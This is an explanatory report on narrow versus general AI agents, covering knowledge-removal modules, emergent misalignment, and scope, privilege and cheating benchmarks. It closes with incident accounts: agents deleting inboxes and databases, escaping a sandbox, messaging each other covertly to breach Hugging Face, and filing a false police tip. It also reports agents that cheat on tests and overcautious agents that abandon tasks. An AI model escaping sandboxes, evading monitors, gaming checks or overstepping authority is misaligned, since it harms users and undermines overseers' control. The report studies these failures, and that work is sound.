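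The GRAM method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on text about viruses, it uses both its general parameters and the virus module to predict the next word. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the general parameters only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. Most of the virus-specific knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete for users who shouldn't have that knowledge.

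The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. When a subject's module was deleted, the model did about as badly on that subject as one trained on filtered data, and it resisted attempts to reteach the subject. Modules could also be deleted in combination, so the four give 16 possible versions of the model, which would take 16 training runs to produce by filtering.

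GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when half of the training text had no subject label, because filtering then let unlabeled virus papers into the general data. The researchers measured how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted text on the removed subjects as well as each method's model did. The figure was 85 percent for filtering and 60 percent for GRAM. GRAM's figure is still high because predicting a sentence about viruses largely means predicting ordinary English. For the same reason, the figure doesn't measure how much dangerous help the model could still give.

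The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers did not train any of the models to follow instructions. Nobody knows, therefore, whether the separation would survive the training that turns a language model into an agent. Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of cybersecurity, where the same knowledge helps people fix a flaw or exploit it.

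### Whether a narrow skill needs broad training

GRAM and data filtering both start from broad training and leave out a few subjects. Training a model only on data for its job is much harder. When Sasaki and colleagues trained randomly initialized models only on their narrow data, the models never learned to produce usable language.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial task to investigate why. A small network receives a string of ones and zeros and has to work out whether certain positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. Four easy tasks each involved four positions, and a hard task combined all 16. Of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard tasks together, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained on the hard task alone learned it, even after 2 billion examples. A network that can already do the easy tasks only has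 to combine their four results to do the hard one. Otherwise it has to find the right 16 positions all at once.

Recognizing a forged letter might similarly depend on simpler skills that no set of invoices would teach, such as noticing that a polite request is oddly urgent. Michaud and colleagues caution that their task is contrived. They point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad range of text, so some real skills can be learned from narrow training.

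They also tried to make a narrow model from a broad one by removing neurons from Llama 3.2 1B and retraining the rest on Python code. Removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed to matter least for Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. This helps explain why GRAM has to direct knowledge into modules during training instead of looking for it afterward. Pruning a general model still took less data than training a small one from scratch. But the researchers did not check what else the pruned model could do, so it may have known a good deal besides Python.

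### How narrow training can change a model's other behavior

Fine-tuning on one subject can affect how a model behaves on others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. A Japanese-language press summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

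The misalignment did not appear when the users in the training examples had deliberately asked for insecure code, as a referee noted in the journal's *Peer Review File*, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. A programming teacher might want such code, but slipping it to someone who trusts you is malicious, and the model may have learned to be an assistant that would do this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. The paper describes a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that corresponds to a kind of character. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), other researchers have argued that "be bad in general" is a more stable lesson for a model to learn than "be bad at this one task".

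Most studies of the effect have relied on at most a few dozen questions and a single score. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They used 3,202 test items on eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination, and left out those on the same subject as the training. Models with nearly the same overall score could behave badly in very different ways, so a firm that tested its agent only for abusive language, for example, could miss a new tendency to deceive.

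For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained a copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no emergent misalignment. Narrow training therefore seems safe in this respect as long as the examples are good, which gives a firm another reason to check its past payments before fine-tuning an agent on them.

Good training examples can still weaken a model's refusals, which Domingues and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Sasaki and colleagues found that after ordinary training on medicine, all four models they tested answered a larger share of harmful questions. The training data contained many examples of answering questions and perhaps few of declining them. A developer that specializes a model should therefore repeat its general safety tests afterward, even if the agent will only handle invoices.

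### What an agent has to know to notice harm

An agent can also do harm because it knows too little. When several narrow agents share the firm's work, the one that makes payments sees a valid invoice and a registered account, but not that the account changed last week. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that AI safeguards without a request's real-world context allow some harmful requests and refuse some legitimate ones. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Each agent's partial view of the work may be one reason.

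To catch the forged letter, the invoice agent needs to see the letter, the supplier's usual address and the date the register changed. A model whose knowledge of how fraud works has been removed may see all of these and still miss the forgery, so the agent also needs to know that fraudsters pose as suppliers and ask for a change of account. It should also know the honest reasons for changing accounts, such as a merger or a bankruptcy, or it will stop every change.

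Supporters of narrow systems can reply that limiting what a model knows also removes dangerous abilities. A model that doesn't know how to make a pathogen can't explain it, however cleverly someone asks, so its safety in that case doesn't depend on its judgment. O'Brien and colleagues' results support this for hazards that require rare and precise knowledge, provided the agent can't look it up. The invoice agent would lose nothing useful if its developer filtered out virology.

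But the invoice agent needs no rare knowledge to pay the wrong account, email the supplier list to a stranger or delete a file. To prevent these mistakes, the firm has to rely on restricted tools or on the model's judgment. Fraud is a harder case because the agent needs to understand it to recognize it. Without that understanding, the agent would be less useful to a fraudster who wanted help writing a letter, but it would also be easier to deceive. This would lower j in the break-even calculation, the chance that judgment catches the hazard.

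The firm can supply some of the missing facts without giving the agent more power. For example, it could let the agent see when each supplier's account last changed and who changed it, but not edit the register. An attacker would have little room to plant an instruction in a date and a name from the firm's own records, and a model that understands fraud would have a reason to question a payment to an account that changed a week earlier.

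## Tests of whether agents keep to their scope and notice harm

Even when the invoice agent has the right facts, it may overlook them or do something nobody asked for. Several research groups have built benchmarks to measure how often agents do this. No outside software blocks forbidden actions in these tests, so an agent avoids them only because of its instructions or training.

### Declining requests outside the job

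In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used prompts to turn general-purpose models into 21 job-scoped assistants, including one for a bank. Each prompt described the assistant's role, what it should and should not answer, and how to refuse. The researchers asked every assistant 50 questions about its job and 3,351 factual exam questions about other subjects. They also had another model reword the exam questions to look like part of the job. For instance, an invoice assistant might get a chemistry question worded as a query about a chemical supplier's bill.

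They tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 6 closed ones. The table gives results in English for seven of them.

| Model | Answered questions about the job | Refused plain questions outside it | Refused disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
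| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Qwen-3 refused almost every plain question outside its job but fewer than a third of the disguised ones. Mistral and GPT-4o mini refused many more of the disguised questions, but they also refused 27 and 35 percent of the questions they were supposed to answer. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all three measures, so a model can keep to its job without refusing a lot of legitimate work.

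Answering one disguised question made Llama 3.3 more likely to answer others. In one of the jobs, its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69 to 3 percent after it had answered one. Models refused more disguised questions when Lei and colleagues followed each question with a reminder to forget the text above and focus on the original prompt. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 85 percent of the disguised questions and still answered 98 percent of those about its job. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94 percent of the disguised questions, but its false refusal rate rose from 3 to 43 percent.

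The exam questions were harmless, so a bank would lose little if its assistant answered one. A model that answers a chemistry question might still refuse to reveal a customer's balance, though Lei and colleagues treat such an answer as a sign that the agent has lost control. The newest models in the test date from 2025.

Adding rules to a prompt can also make models worse at following them. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) put between 1 and 20 rules into the prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule told the model to write a certain text under a certain condition, and nobody tried to trick the model. GPT-4o, o3-mini and three other models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the list grew. These models are old too, though Liao and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem in much newer models that check answers against a spec.

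### Staying within what the user authorized

An agent can stay on topic and still violate its scope. If a user asks which emails she could delete and the agent deletes a few promotions itself, she has lost nothing important, so a test that measures only harm would count this as safe. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that also counts such violations.

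They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped, taken from online forums, news reports, legal documents and research. For each, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the user's authorization. They expanded these cases into 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance, healthcare and software, by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure. Every task can be finished without a violation, but the agent is also able to take the forbidden action.

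Each task includes one of 14 triggers, which are circumstances that push an agent toward overstepping.

| Source of pressure | Triggers |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions or settings | An unclear extent; a phrase with two meanings; an old instruction that no longer applies; goals that conflict without a ranking; permissions that conflict |
| Ordinary surroundings | Leftover information from another session; so much material that the agent loses track of a limit; a tempting item beside the task; a permitted route that takes more steps; a changed technical system; a changed social situation; someone without authority who makes the action sound reasonable |
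| An attacker | A planted command; a forged policy or approval |

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5 percent, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6 percent, for GLM 5.3. Rates also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in about 14 percent of runs in two of them and 19 percent in the third. Higher reasoning effort had almost no effect overall.

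Everyday tasks would probably produce fewer violations, because every task here contained a trigger. But the model that judged the runs checked only for actions specified in advance, so it missed any other violations. Scope is also hard to judge. In one run, a user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer counted this as a violation and the judge model did not, but the two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both reviewed.

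Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. Agents overstepped their scope in 17.9 percent of runs where the action would do direct harm and 20.8 percent where it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. If a trained aversion to harm did much to keep agents within their scope, the gap should have been larger. A firm therefore can't assume that a model with good judgment about harm will also respect the limits of its job.

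In the second comparison, ordinary pressure caused more violations (23.5 percent) than attacks did (17.6 percent). Researchers have mostly tested restricted tools against attacks, so their experiments may understate how often an agent needs an external limit.

Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't ask. Asking may not be the cause, since agents may both ask more and overstep less in tasks where the limit is easier to recognize. The "user" was a model that always answered and always refused forbidden actions, whereas the people in Yan's study approved many of the overreaches their assistant proposed.

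False refusals seem to have been rare. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each finished about 95 percent of tasks, so refusals can account for at most 5 percent of their runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash finished only 83 percent, often because it kept exploring. When a user asked for a sales target from the agent's own workspace, it searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user a question before finishing in 46 percent of its runs, but nobody counted how many of the agents' questions were unnecessary. The study appeared in October 2026, a month before GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, so it covers neither.

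### Choosing the least powerful tool that works

A user may authorize several tools that can all do the same task. For example, an agent recording that an employee has a new manager could use the ordinary personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the company's database and bypass the checks. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 such scenarios. Each scenario has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The first call to an ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as server maintenance.

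The researchers tested 11 models and counted how often each used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The rate was 65 percent for the small open model Qwen3-8B, but below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures caused most of the escalation in the better models. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

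When Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety training method to the small model Qwen2.5-7B, its score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 42 to 7 percent, but its rate of unnecessary escalation rose from 50 to 61 percent. As in AuthorizationBench, avoiding harm and staying within narrow authority appear to be partly separate skills.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all the scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They tested two simple remedies. One was an instruction to use the least powerful tool and, after an error, to retry at the same level first. The other was a label on each tool that stated whether it could read, write or administer and gave it a cost from 1 to 10.

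They also found that the original measure understated how often models escalated to powerful tools. It ignored any escalation after a model had tried all three ordinary tools once, even though an ordinary tool always worked on the second call. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 escalated in 18 percent of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87 percent.

| Model | Help given | Used a powerful tool | Finished without one | Did not finish |
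|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | None | 77.2% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| | Instruction | 53.5% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| | Instruction and labels | 39.3% | 51.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 16.0% | 50.9% | 33.1% |
| | Instruction | 4.8% | 68.9% | 26.3% |
| | Instruction and labels | 2.4% | 65.8% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 7.9% | 11.9% | 80.1% |
| | Instruction | 2.0% | 30.0% | 68.0% |
| | Instruction and labels | 3.3% | 20.0% | 76.7% |

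Labels alone mostly delayed escalation. With them, Qwen3.5 tried more of the ordinary tools before turning to a powerful one, but the share of tasks it finished safely rose only from 18.8 to 21.5 percent. The instruction worked better, probably because it told the model to retry, which was the right response to every error in the benchmark. An instruction that fit the errors less well would presumably help less.

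The Claude results measure excessive caution most clearly in these studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it failed to finish four tasks out of five. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors, and reported the failure to the user, although a second call would have worked. It often added that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. An invoice agent that behaved this way would stop paying suppliers whenever the accounting system was briefly down, and a clerk would have to restart the agent. The instruction made Claude both less cautious and safer, because it finished more tasks and used powerful tools less often.

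Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, tried to train a model with 4 billion parameters to use only the authority a task requires. For each of 1,500 practice tasks, they defined how much authority was enough, such as authority to change files, read secrets or contact outside services. During reinforcement learning, the model earned rewards for finishing a task and lost some for using more authority than that.

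On 500 new tasks in the same environment, the share of attempts that the model finished without excess authority rose from 64 to 98 percent. It did just as well on families of tasks left out of its training. But on ToolPrivBench its rate of unnecessary escalation stayed at 45 percent. After training on 400 more tasks, half of them modeled on the kind of problem in ToolPrivBench, the rate fell to 38 percent, or 27 percent when the model was instructed to use the least privilege. These results are from the best of three training runs. Tu and Tu conclude that such training should complement permission checks and sandboxes, not replace them.

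### Harmful requests in professional work

In the tool-choice tests, an agent could compare the options in front of it, but it has less to go on when a user's request is itself harmful and no rule covers it. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) contains 275 such tasks for jobs in law, finance, healthcare and other fields. Most are realistic work assignments with one harmful instruction added. In one, a social worker wants a report on a child's progress that omits the child's aggressive behavior, so that earlier work looks effective. In another, a lawyer wants a memo that plays down a client's legal risks so the firm can keep the client.

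The agents had a web browser and could run code, but had no hazard list. A second model judged whether each agent had carried out the harmful part of its task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 76 percent of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash in 67 percent, GPT-5 in 47 percent and GPT-5.2 in 33 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of the eight models, at 22 percent. These figures may make the models look safer than they are, because the judge counted an agent that produced nothing as safe.

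The models often recognized the harm when asked about it directly. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues showed three models each request and asked whether it had a clearly unsafe intent. They then repeated the question with definitions of the kinds of risk to look for, such as financial loss or discrimination.

| Model | Acted safely as an agent | Recognized the harm when asked | Recognized it with risks defined |
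|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.7% | 73.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.4% | 81.5% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7% | 92.0% | 91.6% |

Much of the failure therefore came from agents not applying their judgment while working. A firm could address this by having a second model review each request before the agent starts. The definitions, a kind of hazard list written in broad categories instead of specific acts, helped the two weaker judges most. Without the definitions, each model wrongly flagged fewer than 4 percent of the original, harmless assignments. The researchers did not measure how often the agents themselves refused harmless work.

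Other remedies were less effective. A line in the prompt telling agents to decline anything unsafe, unethical or illegal reduced the unsafe rate by only 5 to 10 percent. Two small models built to detect unsafe prompts also did poorly. One used a policy written for these tasks and caught about half of the requests. The other used its developer's fixed policy and caught 11 percent.

The break-even example assumed that judgment catches 97 percent of hazards. If the figure were Claude Haiku 4.5's 77.7 percent, the generalist's expected loss per hazardous task would be 22.3, while a job-scoped agent with no list would lose 10. The comparison is rough because SafePro tests whether an agent will go along with a harmful request, whereas the invoice agent has to discover a harm its user doesn't know about to catch the fraudster. SafePro also dates from January 2026, and the OpenAI models in it improved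 with each version.

### Agents that cheat

Newer models have been tested for reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to a good result instead of doing the job properly. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

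GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. A model's developer does not reliably predict its rate, because Gray Swan measured 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, which comes from the same company as Gemini 3.8 Flash. A firm that switched its generalist agent to a cheaper model could multiply the agent's rate of cheating even if it kept the same instructions.

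A model's result on one test is also a poor predictor of its result on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash came last in the tracker, but in AuthorizationBench's comparison of attacks and ordinary pressure it overstepped slightly less often than Claude Sonnet 5. A firm therefore has no single number for a model's judgment to put into the break-even formula, and would have to test the model on hazards like the firm's own.

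Cheating was also more even across developers in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which agents had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a computer system within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent of 475 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent. AISI found that agents asked afterward described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was not a dependable check. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules.

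*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested the effect of putting a hazard list in the prompt, using 22 models and 23 hacking exercises. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs. A prompt that listed prohibited behaviors and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5 percent. Web searches for the answer made up a smaller share of the remaining cheating, and probing the computers that ran the test made up a larger share. A firm that monitored only web searches would therefore have overestimated how well the warning worked. Four models cheated more with a warning than without one, though with only 23 exercises per model, some of those increases could be due to chance.

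These tests measured agents working alone. Anthropic found that teams of agents produced less aligned solutions, which suggests that agents may behave worse in a team. A low rate of cheating by one agent is therefore weak evidence about how several would behave together.

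## Records of agents in everyday and laboratory use

Agents at work run into hazards that nobody chose beforehand, unlike the hazards in a benchmark. Users, journalists and developers have described hundreds of cases that went wrong, but they rarely recorded how often agents did the same work without trouble. These records are therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail.

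### Three collections of cases

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, started with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts until they had 15 reported failures from each forum, sorted these into types, and had a model search samples of the other posts for types they had missed, which gave them 23 types in all. A model then labeled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. When checked against human readings, its labels were usually right, but it missed about a third of the failures. The study counted only complaints about how an agent went about its work, not tasks it was unable to do.

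| What users complained about | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| The agent ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
| It ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| It departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| It acted outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| It took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| It bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| It asked for permission needlessly | 1.2% |

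Users complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask when they should have as about agents that asked needlessly. This doesn't show that agents ask too little more often than too much, because a needless question takes only a few seconds and few people would write a post about it. The 7.5 percent figure for scope is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with the 19.2 percent of AuthorizationBench runs in which agents overstepped.

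Mittal and colleagues checked how well complaints on Reddit reflect experience by surveying 73 people who often used agents. Each participant read descriptions of five types of failure and reported whether they had experienced them. The ranking of the 23 types by experience was almost unrelated to their ranking on Reddit (a correlation of 0.03). For example, 13 of 16 people had used an agent that flattered them or apologized too much, but nobody mentioned this when asked to recall a failure. Only 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control. This may be rare or may happen out of sight, and participants thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice.

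Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for known agent products and for words such as "agent" and "bot", checked each case against news reports, and kept 695. They define agents broadly, and in 453 of the cases a person took part at every step, as in an ordinary chat. In 261 cases, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, and in 91 of these it was working largely on its own. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

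The databases are far from complete. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six were in both. The researchers read 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 more cases that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all. They warn against reading their counts as rates, since a case enters a database only if someone makes it public.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a shorter list from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and it had 44 of them in June 2026. METR chose 18 from its own tests as the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, 3 from an OpenAI post, and 2 from companies that asked not to be named. Anthropic's large share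 probably has more to do with how much it publishes than with how its models compare with others.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived someone. It did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence in any of them, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. But a case in which the agent did erase the evidence would be less likely to make the list, and METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

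Even a very large search may not produce a useful rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, but it missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, which turned up no others as serious. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking, so four in 481 million doesn't measure how often Claude breaks into real systems during hacking tests.

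One disclosure does include enough data to calculate a rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of a hacking test, affecting real people and organizations, in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's generally released models have. Because the model had been told to hack and had unusually few restraints, this rate would be a poor estimate for an invoice agent.

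### An inbox and a database

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, she connected her inbox to an agent built with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work in a person's own accounts. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. The agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks, but in her larger, real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

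The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the deletion of emails only as an attempt. It gives Yue's explanation that the instruction to wait was lost when the harness condensed the older parts of a long session. The harness does this because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

The agent only had to make suggestions, so a connection that could read mail but not delete it would have been enough. Its instructions were complete, but the harness could drop the most important one. It is harder to say whether the model's judgment failed. Without that instruction, the model may have had evidence only that the user wanted a tidier inbox, but deleting hundreds of emails without asking would still be rash.

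Two months later, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine task on a test system at the software company PocketOS. According to Wang and colleagues, it used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that was meant for managing web domains. The token could also be used to delete live data, though nothing about it made this obvious. The agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds, and afterward wrote, "I violated every principle I was given."

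An agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what happened. Still, a ban on deleting live data is one of the first items anyone would put on a coding agent's hazard list. Nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds the deletion took, but a token that worked only for domains would have prevented the loss whether or not the agent followed such a ban.

Another case that Wang and colleagues collected involved an explicit prohibition. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on all changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that a ban typed into a prompt is a request the agent weighs against other requests, not a boundary it cannot cross.

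Approval steps can fail too. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally needed for changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the system it was working on, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues add that an approval step may not cover the operation that matters, or that people may click "yes" out of habit.

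### Results posted to the public

OpenAI had a similar problem with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

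The model was working in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to block outside access. It spent an hour looking for a weakness, got out, and posted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so their good behavior was partly due to a lack of persistence or skill. A firm that tests its agent's limits with one model can't assume that those limits will hold with the next.

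This agent had both of the protections that the job-scoped design recommends: an allowlist with one entry ("only to Slack") and an external limit (the sandbox). But the allowlist depended on the model's obedience, and the sandbox depended on software that turned out to have a flaw. The agent's judgment also failed. It could have asked which of its two conflicting instructions to follow, and it should have inferred the answer from the block. A stronger aversion to harm might not have helped, because sharing a good result with a public contest looks harmless.

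### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious of these cases began as a test of hacking ability. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access, but could reach one shared service that supplied software packages. They used flaws in this service to exchange messages and get onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers, and obtained passwords and some private data. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model.

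OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these. As the agents used more reasoning effort, some tried increasingly risky methods instead of giving up. Most already had the hidden text, but they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found it, so they continued the attack to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the extra break-ins did not improve their scores.

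OpenAI published parts of the agents' written reasoning. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead to get the solution. Another paused because its task did not cover Hugging Face. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorization. Others refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Many of these agents ran on the same model, so one copy of a model can refuse while another, facing much the same choice, goes ahead. A firm that tests one copy of its agent a few times might see only the refusals.

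The models ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure what they could do. In a later test, using the public ChatGPT's harness and prompt cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100, so the breach is probably a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do this. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but had not applied them to the original tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

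People had missed earlier signs as well. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled an outage of the shared service in July did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warnings. METR and the research group Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the May warnings and most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

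### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a less dramatic case that bears more directly on what a hazard list can cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page that had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer.

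Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a model with a hazard list that barred it from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The list did not mention submitting forms. A ban on all forms would have closed that gap, but it would also have ruled out much of what people do on web pages. A ban on false statements to the police would have been narrower, but whoever wrote the list would have had to foresee that a test of web browsing could lead to one.

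The model's judgment was supposed to cover what the list left out. Most people would realize that a made-up witness statement could waste detectives' time and hurt a grieving family. The model probably handled the form as another exercise, without accounting for either risk.

The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department learned of it only when Anthropic got in touch more than eleven weeks later. In a separate case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step, so a better hazard list might not have been enough. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

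Anthropic describes most of the behavior in this report as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Other examples include reaching data available only for a fee. The police tip doesn't fit this description well because no restriction blocked the model. Anthropic considers all these cases much less severe than the four break-ins it found during hacking tests.

### Break-ins that the model took for a simulation

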